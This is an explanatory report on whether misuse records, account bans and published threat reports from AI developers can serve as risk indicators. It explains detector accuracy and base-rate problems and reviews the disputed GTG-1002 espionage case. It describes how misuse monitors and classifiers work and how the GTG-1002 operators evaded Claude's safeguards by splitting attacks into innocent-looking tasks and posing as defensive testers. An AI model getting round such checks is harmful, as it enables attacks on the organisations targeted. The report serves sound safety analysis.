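# Misuse Reports and Account Bans as Risk Indicators for AI Developers

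## What misuse reports and risk indicators are

Misuse is the use of an AI model by a person or group to cause or prepare harm, against the rules of the company that made the model. Companies that run their models as online services, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), keep finding cases of misuse, such as a fraudster polishing messages to job seekers, a state hacking group debugging its scripts, or a user uploading images of child abuse. The companies ban the accounts, pass some cases to the authorities and publish part of what they found. These records exist mainly for enforcement, but a risk manager would also like to use them to measure how much danger the models pose and whether the safeguards are working. A number used in this way is called a risk indicator. Most of the difficulties in using misuse records as risk indicators arise because nobody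 designed them for that purpose.

### The records a developer holds

Much of the detection is automatic. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's law on online services, describes classifiers, which are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to spot particular types of rule-breaking during a conversation. For images, Anthropic compares a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each upload with databases of known child sexual abuse material. A hit from either system is an automated flag, which marks activity for attention. Classifier flags in particular can be wrong.

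Anthropic accepts abuse reports from users alongside its automated detection, but a chatbot conversation usually involves only one person. If that person is the threat actor (the person, group or state body behind the misuse), no one in the conversation has a reason to report it. Victims encounter the result elsewhere, in an email or on a social network. Anthropic's investigators therefore also take leads from intelligence partners and public sources, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence* page.

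An account ban records how the company responded to a case. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but this figure doesn't measure how many people did harm. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that the company bans people for repeatedly breaching its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, or breaking the terms of service.

The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) set up the CyberTipline in 1998 to receive reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, and federal law requires US companies to report cases they become aware of. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. AI developers file a small part of the total. OpenAI filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, and Anthropic filed 15,079. The number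 of reports can exceed the number of offenders, because OpenAI may file several for the same user or the same image, and it files supplements when it learns more about a serious case. Reports also overlap with account bans. OpenAI's child safety team reports each instance and immediately bans the account, according to the company's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, so adding the two counts together can count a single upload twice.

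A threat report is a developer's published description of operations it has disrupted. An operation is a connected effort by one threat actor, often across many accounts. Disrupting it usually means banning those accounts and sharing what the investigators learned. A threat report gives far more detail than a ban statistic, including who the actor seems to have been and what they were trying to do, but it covers only a handful of cases chosen by the company.

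### Who publishes, and since when

OpenAI began publishing misuse reports in February 2024 with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), written after an exchange of information with Microsoft. The report announced that OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to five groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues' *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), this made OpenAI the first AI research lab to publish such reports. By October 2025 the company had disrupted more than 40 networks, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The series has continued since. Some reports collect several cases and others cover only one, as OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) does, so the number of reports in a year is a poor guide to the number of operations.

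Anthropic's series of misuse reports starts with *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), which has March 2025 in its title but came out on 23 April. More reports followed in August and November 2025. The next, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September 2026 and covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

Google publishes through its Threat Intelligence Group, which studies hackers in general as well as users of Google's own models. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) dates its first analysis of AI misuse to January 2025, and the latest report is its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from November. Because the group also studies hackers who use other companies' models, the number of cases in its reports is not a count of Gemini misuse. For example, one of the 2025 cases was malware that a Russian state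 group used against Ukraine, which got its commands from Qwen, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that Google does not make.

Regular statistics are published separately and are even newer. Anthropic opened its Transparency Hub on 27 February 2025 with figures on bans, appeals and reports to NCMEC (Anthropic, 2025). The ban figures cover half-year periods, starting with July to December 2024, so by late 2026 there are four data points, which is very little data for estimating a trend.

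### Risk indicators, control indicators and limits

Other industries have long had terms for turning records like these into decisions. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of the organisation SaferAI, adapts these terms to AI developers. It starts from a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. Ideally, this is a probability multiplied by a severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, it can be the probability of a described event. The paper gives the example of a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

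Developers can't measure such a probability directly, so they need proxies. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of a risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a measurable signal of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests it blocks. Each indicator has a limit, which Campos and colleagues call a threshold. When the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator has to meet a corresponding one.

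The two limits and the tolerance depend on each other, so fixing any two determines the third. Suppose a developer will tolerate 10 successful frauds a year through its model and expects 100 attempts, all equally harmful. Its safeguards must then stop 90% of them. If attempts rise to 200 and the tolerance stays the same, the safeguards must stop 95%. A developer whose best safeguard stops only 90% would have to bring attempts back down or admit that it is tolerating 20 frauds a year. If a developer cannot reach the required level of control, Campos and colleagues say it should halt development until it can.

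Campos and colleagues give an example, which they label fictional, that links a test score to a security standard. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must protect the model against theft at a specified security level to keep the risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million under 1% a year. They concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of control keeps the risk within the tolerance.

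Misuse records can serve as both risk indicators and control indicators in this scheme. Campos and colleagues treat the model's capabilities as the most important risk indicator, but they add that after deployment developers can use measures closer to real harm, such as real-world incidents tracked through API logs (the records of requests that other software sends to the model). A serious enough run of incidents could then trigger new safeguards, which is useful if the modelling before release was too optimistic. They also want developers to watch for changes outside the company, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime. Their possible control indicators include the number of jailbroken interactions per month, in which a user got past the model's safeguards.

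The same logs can feed both risk indicators and control indicators. A rise in bans is bad news as a risk indicator, because more people seem to be attempting harm, but it may be good news as a control indicator, because the enforcement team is catching more of them. A company that puts bans on a dashboard without deciding which of the two it means can interpret any change as it likes.

The framework is a proposal, not an industry standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists it among several independent proposals and notes that existing AI risk standards mostly address older, narrower systems. Two of the framework's authors also worked on that review. Practice lags behind the theory. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one provider scored 0% for setting numerical limits on its risk indicators. It had named unexpected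 usage patterns after deployment as a key risk to track but set no level at which it would act on them.

### Lagging and leading indicators

Safety managers also sort indicators by timing. A lagging indicator, such as a factory's injury rate, measures events that have already happened. A leading indicator changes before the events it is meant to warn of. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, describes leading indicators as measures of the events that lead up to injuries and illnesses.

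*Health and Safety Programs*, from Canada's occupational health centre (CCOHS), gives an everyday example. An office that wants clean air can count how many employees are trained in air quality and how many complaints it gets about bad air. The training count should change first, because trained employees look after the furnace and notice condensation on the windows, while complaints arrive once people are already breathing bad air. The office can use the complaints to check whether the training is working.

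In AI, capability tests are a leading measure, since testers can run them before any criminal has used the model, and account bans are a lagging one. Before its first threat report, OpenAI had worked with outside security experts to test how much GPT-4 could help an attacker, and found only limited gains over existing tools. In February 2024 it closed the accounts of five groups, which had mostly used them to translate, look up public information and fix code. OpenAI judged this consistent with the earlier test results.

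The distinction between leading and lagging indicators is less firm than it looks. Hopkins, an Australian researcher on industrial accidents, called it "rather more problematic" in *Thinking About Process Safety Indicators*. Whether a misuse number leads or lags depends on which event it is compared with. In one of Anthropic's 2025 cases, an actor used Claude to build tools for breaking into security cameras with leaked passwords. The ban lagged the misuse, since the actor had already done the work with Claude. But Anthropic had no confirmation that anyone had used the tools on a camera, so the ban may well have come before any break-ins. OpenAI made a similar point in 2024 when it wrote that watching the most sophisticated actors gives it a signal about practices that may spread. An indicator therefore needs to be tied to a specific event. For example, bans for building intrusion tools could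 be treated as an early sign of intrusions.

A risk indicator also has to count events related to the risk it is meant to track. *Thinking about process safety* (Hopkins, 2009) describes the Esso gas plant at Longford in Australia, which had an impeccable rate of lost-time injuries while managing its major hazards quite poorly. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so the good injury record was no evidence that explosions were unlikely. For the same reason, a total made up mostly of spam and location bans is probably a poor warning of a rare catastrophe.

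### What a doubling can mean

Interpreting a change in the count requires three more terms. Exposure is the amount of use in which misuse could occur, for example the number of active accounts. The misuse rate is the number of acts of misuse per unit of exposure. The detection rate is the share of actual misuse that the developer finds. Leaving wrongful bans aside, the number of bans for misuse is roughly the product of these three, and the developer usually knows only exposure with any confidence.

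Imagine a service with 10 million active accounts, of which one in a thousand is misusing the model. That makes 10,000 accounts. The developer detects 20% of them and bans 2,000. The next quarter it bans 4,000. Any of these changes would produce that figure on its own:

| What changed | Accounts misusing the model | Bans | Misusing accounts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first quarter) | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
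| Twice as many users | 20,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Twice the misuse per user | 20,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| A detector that finds 40% | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| A wider rule, adding 2,000 bans for unsupported locations | 10,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

If bans double because the detector improved, less misuse gets through, and an alert based on the number of bans would go off even though the situation had improved. User growth and rising misuse per user produce the same totals but call for different responses. If only the number of users has grown, the typical user is no more dangerous than before, but there is twice as much misuse to deal with. Several of these factors will usually change in the same quarter.

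Broadening a reporting requirement can affect the number of reports more than all other factors. In 2024 the US Congress passed the REPORT Act, which extended mandatory reporting to cover child sex trafficking and online enticement. Reports of child sex trafficking rose more than tenfold, from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* attributes the increase to the law.

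A change in who reports can have the same effect. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, but more than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, which had scanned its AI training data for abuse images. Amazon's reports contained no usable information about an offender or a victim. About 182,000 of the remaining reports involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. Treating the 1.5 million total as a count of such cases would overstate them by a factor of about eight.

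### Questions for a risk officer

Anyone building an indicator from these records, or judging one that a company presents, needs to answer the following questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. How does an act of misuse become an entry in the count, and what drops out or appears twice along the way?
2. How does a company choose the cases in its threat reports, and what can an outsider infer from them?
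3. How much misuse does the developer never detect?
4. When the count rises, is there more misuse or better detection?
5. How serious is the misuse, given that a spam account and an attack on a hospital each add one to the total?
6. How long after the act does the signal arrive, and what does a count of zero show?
7. Which number should the developer track, at what level should it trigger action, and who then has to act?
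8. Which decisions can misuse records support, and which need other evidence?

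## How an act of misuse becomes a recorded count

In one case Anthropic published in April 2025, a fraudster posed as a hiring manager and wrote to job seekers, mostly in Eastern Europe. Claude rewrote the fraudster's clumsy English to read like a native speaker's, which is help that many honest people also ask for. Anthropic found the operation and banned the actor, but a case like this can easily be missed at some stage before it is counted. An honest user can also be counted by mistake.

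### From request to flag

A request often contains little evidence of misuse. The recruitment messages were harmful because the sender was not a hiring manager, and a request for better grammar doesn't reveal that. Some traffic is also never inspected. Anthropic's analysis of how people use Claude in *Clio* (2024) excluded certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose conversations it had agreed not to retain.

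The model then answers or refuses. A refusal stops that exchange, but the attempt is recorded only if the developer logs refusals or a detector flags the conversation.

Detectors usually work in stages, because checking every message with a large model would be expensive. OpenAI's system card (published safety documentation) for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, describes two tiers. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model trained for safety work decides which threat category, if any, the response falls into, and blocks high-risk responses. Recruitment fraud falls under none of these subjects, so only another detector could flag it.

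Google uses a similar arrangement for Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model processes a prompt. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a larger model. In the paper's tests, this combination made fewer errors than either detector alone, although only 8% of cases went to the larger model.

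Staged detection misses any misuse that the first stage rates as harmless, because the second stage never sees it. Developers can compensate by making the first stage oversensitive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes filters for Claude, tested mainly on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In a month-long trial, the first stage sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries.

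Some of the flags will be wrong. In 2024 Anthropic found that its classifiers often flagged requests for résumé help, possibly because résumés contain a lot of personal information and the classifiers were meant to detect attempts to track people. They also flagged harmless security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. In other areas they flagged too few conversations, including only 31% of a group made up of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Anthropic identified these errors by comparing the flags with ratings from another Claude model, so the comparison also depends on that model's judgment.

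### Other detection channels

Hash matching can't detect an abuse image that nobody has added to the database. Anthropic runs these checks on its own products, so they may miss images that reach Claude through other companies' software.

Hashes and classifiers help little when every conversation looks harmless and the misuse is visible only in the pattern across accounts. Anthropic built Clio partly to find such patterns. The tool summarised conversations and grouped similar ones so that staff could look for suspicious groups. In one group, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke a rule by itself, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

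Authorised staff reviewed suspicious groups of conversations by hand, and Anthropic took no automatic action based on Clio alone. Clio could not find a single extreme conversation, because one conversation doesn't form a group. It also could not prove that a type of misuse was absent.

By spring 2025 Anthropic's investigators were combining Clio, ordinary classifiers and hierarchical summarisation (which summarises conversations and then summarises the summaries) in cases like the recruitment fraud. Anthropic calls this work a "safety net" for harms that its large-scale detection misses. Its current *Threat Intelligence* page mentions leads from outside the company and "detection tools", which it does not name.

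Each of these channels brings in cases that the others would miss. The same case can also come in through two channels, and someone then has to merge the entries. The overlap is worth recording before merging, because it helps estimate how much misuse none of the channels caught.

### Review, linking and the ban

When an account crosses a risk threshold in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, OpenAI may send it to a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. Cybersecurity cases are particularly hard to judge because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, harmful prompts look very much like requests from people defending their own systems. A reviewer can mistake an attacker for a security researcher and clear the account, or make the opposite mistake and ban the researcher.

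Investigators also look for other accounts that belong to the same actor. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company traced accounts to three AI developers that were using Claude's answers to train their own models. The clues included network addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Investigators may ban an uninvolved user if they link accounts by mistake, and an account they fail to link stays active or is recorded later as if it belonged to someone new.

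Linking is harder when one account serves many people, such as when a business builds an app on a developer's API. OpenAI lets these customers attach an identifier to each end user's traffic so that OpenAI can act against one person. Without identifiers, a ban could cut off the whole app but would add only one to the number of banned accounts.

Confirmed misuse doesn't always end in a ban. OpenAI may watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to some capabilities, suspend it, or ban it. Anthropic may also warn or suspend users, but the enforcement figure on its Transparency Hub is the number of banned accounts. Appeal results can help show how many of those bans were wrong.

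### The count as a formula

All of these stages fit into one formula:

recorded count = (exposure × misuse rate × detection rate × share acted on and recorded) + false positives

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, and 1 in 10,000 of them, or 1,000 accounts, are misusing the model. The detector catches 90% of these, or 900. If reviewers ban 80% of those and give the rest a warning or the benefit of the doubt, they add 720 correct entries to the count.

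Even if the detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other 9,999,000 accounts, it produces about 10,000 false positives. Only 900 of the roughly 10,900 flags are right, so the detector's precision is about 8%. Precision is this low despite the low false-positive rate because there are almost 10,000 innocent accounts for every guilty one, which statisticians call a base-rate problem.

Human review makes the result usable. If reviewers mistakenly confirm 1% of the false flags, about 100 innocent accounts end up banned:

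| | Accounts misusing the model | Innocent accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | – |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| Banned after review | 720 | 100 | 88% |

Automatic bans would have cut off about 10,000 innocent customers to stop 900 people. Reviewing the flags is feasible, but at ten minutes per case it would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. A better detector could reduce this work, but for half of its flags to be right without any review, it could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent account in 11,000.

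The base rate also determines which number is worth tracking. If misuse doubled in this example, bans would rise by 88% but flags by only 8%, because almost all flags are false alarms, and their number wouldn't change. If misuse stayed the same but the detector's false-flag rate rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, flags would rise by 92% and bans by only about 12%. Raw flags are therefore a poor risk indicator when misuse is rare. Bans after review are much better, as long as the reviewers keep to the same standard and keep up with the flags.

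### How accurate current detectors are

Developers and researchers have published several accuracy figures for misuse detectors, but none can go directly into the formula. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 reports the recall of its monitoring system, the share of high-risk cases it caught, as 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The system checks both the user's prompts and the model's responses. This seems to help, since recall in biology was lower for prompts (87.7%) and for responses (89.7%) than it was overall.

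OpenAI made the test deliberately hard. It used borderline cases from real traffic, invented examples, and conversations supplied by its investigations team. The detection rate in everyday use could be higher, because some misuse is blatant, or lower, because OpenAI can't collect test cases from misuse that nobody has noticed. OpenAI reports recall but no false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how many innocent people the system would flag.

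A detector's false-positive rate can vary greatly with the traffic it monitors. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a probe on a model made by their company, Reflection AI. They divided conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations in the test set. At the same settings, it flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, probably because the test set contained much more security work that resembles an attack. A developer that took its false-positive rate from the test set would greatly overestimate how many false alarms ordinary programmers would trigger.

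The two main figures from this test also use different units, so combining them would not give a valid precision. The 93.1% is a share of chunks, while the 5.44% is a share of whole conversations.

Benchmarks also contain far more misuse than real traffic does. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on simulated conversations between users and AI agents. In one part of the benchmark, where half of the conversations were harmful, one of the better monitors caught 94% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. About nine in ten of its flags would be correct. If only 1 in 10,000 conversations were harmful, as in the example above, about one in a thousand of the same monitor's flags would be correct. Pramod and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which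 doesn't depend on how common misuse is.

Replacing a detector can also greatly change the number of flags. The Claude filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of real queries, while a system reported in 2025 had flagged 0.38%. Anyone measuring misuse by blocked queries would have seen a fall of almost 90%, even if users had behaved as before. The paper presents the lower rate as an improvement, which makes sense if most of the flagged queries were harmless. A risk officer comparing flags over time should record which version of the detector produced them, and ideally run the old and new versions on the same traffic for a while.

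### Refused attempts and completed misuse

A flag may mean that someone got harmful help from the model, or only that someone asked for it. Pramod and colleagues tested whether monitors can distinguish the two. They took 548 simulated conversations in which an AI agent carries out a harmful task and made copies in which the agent refuses instead. In some copies, the agent refused at the first harmful step, so it never did anything harmful. The monitors were meant to judge the agent's actions, but most of the language models used as monitors flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies, far above the 10% limit on false positives. In practice, such monitors would flag many users whose requests the model declines.

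The benchmark treats these flags as errors because the agent did no harm. An enforcement team might reasonably disagree, because someone who keeps asking for help with an attack is worth knowing about even if the model refuses every time. OpenAI treats repeated attempts as possible grounds for enforcement. But a count that mixes refused attempts with completed misuse can't show how much harmful help people received.

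Better refusals would widen the gap between the number of misuse attempts and the number of harmful answers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If 1,000 real attempts were refused at the same rates and no other safeguard blocked them, the number of harmful answers would fall from 410 to 85. A monitor that flagged every attempt would count 1,000 with either model. Real attempts won't match the test exactly, but a new model can lower the count of harmful answers without changing the count of attempts.

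Recording the model's response with each confirmed case therefore makes sense. The number of attempts can then serve as a risk indicator, and the share of attempts that the model answered can serve as a control indicator. Neither indicator measures whether anyone used an answer to cause harm. In the recruitment fraud case, for example, Anthropic had not confirmed that the fraudster scammed anyone.

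Some cases don't fit neatly into either group because the monitor intervenes early. The benchmark includes harmful conversations where the user spread a task over several requests. In only 33–50% of these, monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first flag between the first harmful step and the completion of the task. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. If a developer blocks a conversation at that point, it can't know whether the user would have carried out the plan. "Stopped before completion" would be a more accurate label for these cases than "refused" or "completed".

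### Choosing what to count

The count also depends on whether one entry stands for a message, an account, a person or an operation. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 show how much this matters. Three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used Claude for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic's terms didn't allow these companies to do it with Claude. The same campaigns give very different totals:

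| Unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Exchanges with Claude | More than 16 million |
| Fraudulent accounts | About 24,000 |
| People | Not disclosed |
| Operations | 3 |

If Anthropic banned all of the accounts, the campaigns added about 24,000 to its ban total but only three to a count of operations. Those 24,000 bans are equal to about 0.2% of the 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, so an alarm set on total bans would probably have missed what Anthropic described as copying on an industrial scale.

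Classifiers naturally work on single messages, so they can miss a campaign spread across many of them. In one set of campaigns, a typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks innocent. The misuse became clear only when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt. Clio's search-engine case was similar, with a violation that was clear across the group but absent from every individual conversation.

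Message counts also don't convert directly into account counts. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless queries. A user who sends 100 harmless queries then has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. On a service with 10 million such users, almost half a million would be falsely flagged at least once. Requiring several flags before acting would protect most of them, but in practice errors tend to cluster on particular users. A Dungeons & Dragons player whose monster descriptions trigger the filter could be flagged every weekend.

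Developers ban accounts, and accounts are easy to count, but actors can replace them. Anthropic found that when it banned one account in the networks behind these campaigns, a new one took its place. If an actor always keeps 100 accounts running and the developer bans all of them once a week, the developer records 1,300 bans in a quarter. If it bans them every day instead, it records about 9,100, still from a single actor. Accounts can also carry requests from more than one kind of customer. The companies reached Claude through resellers, and one reseller's network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

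Counting people would be more useful than counting accounts for many purposes, but a developer often can't tell how many people are behind an account. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic traced accounts to specific researchers but did not publish how many.

The number of operations comes closest to the number of separate threats, and replacing a banned account doesn't inflate it. But it depends on how well investigators link accounts. They can count one operation as two if they miss a link, or merge two operations if they link accounts by mistake. Operations also vary widely in size. MiniMax's campaign involved more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot's more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek's more than 150,000, so the largest was nearly 90 times the size of the smallest.

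If a developer gives each confirmed case an operation number and lists the case's accounts and flagged exchanges under it, staff can later count operations, accounts or exchanges. A misuse rate needs the same unit in its numerator and denominator, such as misusing accounts divided by active accounts. Operations have no obvious denominator because nobody counts the harmless groups that use a service, so it is simplest to track the number of operations per quarter.

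## How to read a company's published threat report

Outsiders know about the three distillation campaigns because Anthropic decided to describe them. Nobody outside a developer can see its internal list of operations, so anyone who wants to count them has to work from threat reports. Except where the law requires it to report certain incidents, each company decides which operations to describe, when, and in how much detail.

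### What the reports contain

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) is a set of seven case studies. Most describe, in order, who the actor seems to be, how it behaved, what it got from the model and what impact it had. It helps to read the impact section first, because OpenAI often qualifies its earlier claims there. In the "Date Bait" case, scammers who were very likely in Cambodia ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. OpenAI introduces the network as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". In the impact section, it explains that its main evidence was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, and that it couldn't verify their claims.

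Threat actors also exaggerate to each other. In October 2026 OpenAI described Russian operatives who used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. The operatives sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

Anthropic's September 2026 report is broader, covering seven areas of harm: hacking, propaganda campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, work on conventional weapons, and distillation. Anthropic gives each group a number with the prefix GTG, for "generative threat group", and describes what the group did with Claude. It also tries to estimate uplift, which is how much more harm a group could do with AI than without it. For several hacking cases, it publishes indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that other organisations can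 search for in their own systems.

Both companies see an operation mainly through its use of their own model. Anthropic may find a propaganda campaign while the organisers are still writing the material, earlier than a social network would, but it can't see what happens once the material leaves Claude. For that, it relies on public sources and data from other companies.

Data from outside the company can tie an account to a real attack. In October 2025 OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts whose activity overlapped with hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had described. In at least one case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, a link that chat logs alone could not have shown.

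Google is better placed to make such matches. The May 2026 report from Google Threat Intelligence Group draws on Gemini, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for clients. Gemini logs can show what a hacker asked for, and a Mandiant investigation can show what the hacker did inside the victim's network. If the same script appears in both, Google knows that the hacker used Gemini's help. But Mandiant mostly sees organisations that noticed a break-in and asked for help, so this evidence also has a selection problem.

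### Why a tally of cases measures publishing choices

Anthropic writes that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. Cases selected this way can show that a kind of misuse has happened at least once, but not how common it is. Ordinary romance scams could outnumber autonomous hacking campaigns a thousand to one and still get less space in the report, because readers learn little from another familiar scam.

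Selecting cases for novelty also distorts trends. The first few groups to let an AI agent run a break-in are newsworthy. Once dozens of groups do it, another case may not be novel enough to publish, so the number of published cases could fall while the practice spreads.

Companies consider more than size when they choose which operations to report. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two networks of accounts that probably originated in China. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other attacked US tariffs and technology policy, and accounts connected with it spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest of six categories of reach but said it mattered because of what it revealed about the operators' intentions. OpenAI has a commercial interest in data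 centres and in its own reputation, and a company with other interests might well have left out such a small operation. These interests don't make the findings wrong, and the social network X appears to have suspended some of the accounts independently.

In June 2026, OpenAI also switched from publishing collections of cases to publishing shorter reports on one or two operations each. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026), published in July, covers a single network in Cambodia. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes the October report, which covers the Russian operatives and an Iranian campaign.

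| OpenAI report | Case studies |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 |
| October 2025 | 7 |
| February 2026 | 7 |
| June 2026 | 2 |
| July 2026 | 1 |
| August 2026 | 1 |
| October 2026 | 2 |

From June to October 2025, OpenAI published two reports containing 17 case studies. In the same months of 2026, it published at least four reports containing six case studies in total. The number of reports at least doubled while the number of cases fell by about two-thirds, but neither change is evidence about the amount of misuse. OpenAI may have started publishing each investigation as it finished.

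Even a careful tally can count a case twice. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) is a web page that reproduces a case study from the October 2025 report, and at least one other case from that report also has its own page. The scam page is dated 1 October, but the full report came out on 7 October, so a program that collects pages by date would treat them as two publications.

Cases also overlap between companies. With the help of a report by Anthropic, OpenAI discovered in 2025 that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed was linked to an actor OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. Adding the two companies' totals would count that actor twice.

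The number of operations in a single report can be uncertain. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists 37 of the GTG numbers that identify groups in Anthropic's September 2026 report, but it omits at least two, GTG-20006 and GTG-50021. One number can also stand for several sets of people. GTG-50014 covers multiple clusters of suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who used their own tools.

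A running total from the company avoids some of these problems, but its wording can limit what it counts. OpenAI's figure of more than 40 networks by October 2025 covers those the company had "disrupted and reported", so it excludes any that OpenAI disrupted but did not report.

### GTG-1002, a disputed case

Arguments over how far to trust a threat report intensified after Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. It published the report on 13 November, about two months after detecting the campaign.

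Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them. The operators built a framework that split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate individually, and they told Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, and believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention.

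The public evidence consisted of a diagram of the system, a description of each phase and two example timelines. In one timeline, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. Anthropic based its 80–90% estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests but didn't publish the calculation.

The estimate also depends on what counts as part of the work. The full report gives Claude's share of "tactical operations", but Anthropic's blog post of the same title calls it a share of "the campaign". The difference matters because humans had to build the framework first, and including that labour would lower Claude's share. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building the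 framework the hardest part of the whole system.

Other published figures were wrong. Anthropic first wrote in its post that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. A day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second, so the original rate was probably too high by a factor of hundreds. CyberScoop's article opened by reporting that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had written that they targeted about 30 and got into a few.

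Security researchers complained most about the indicators of compromise missing from Anthropic's report. With these, Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an organisation can check its own records for the same tools or attacking computers and, if it finds them, infer that it was a victim too. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that the attackers used off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had actually accelerated. The researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

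Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it had information-sharing agreements with. He also gave CyberScoop some of the reasons for blaming China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

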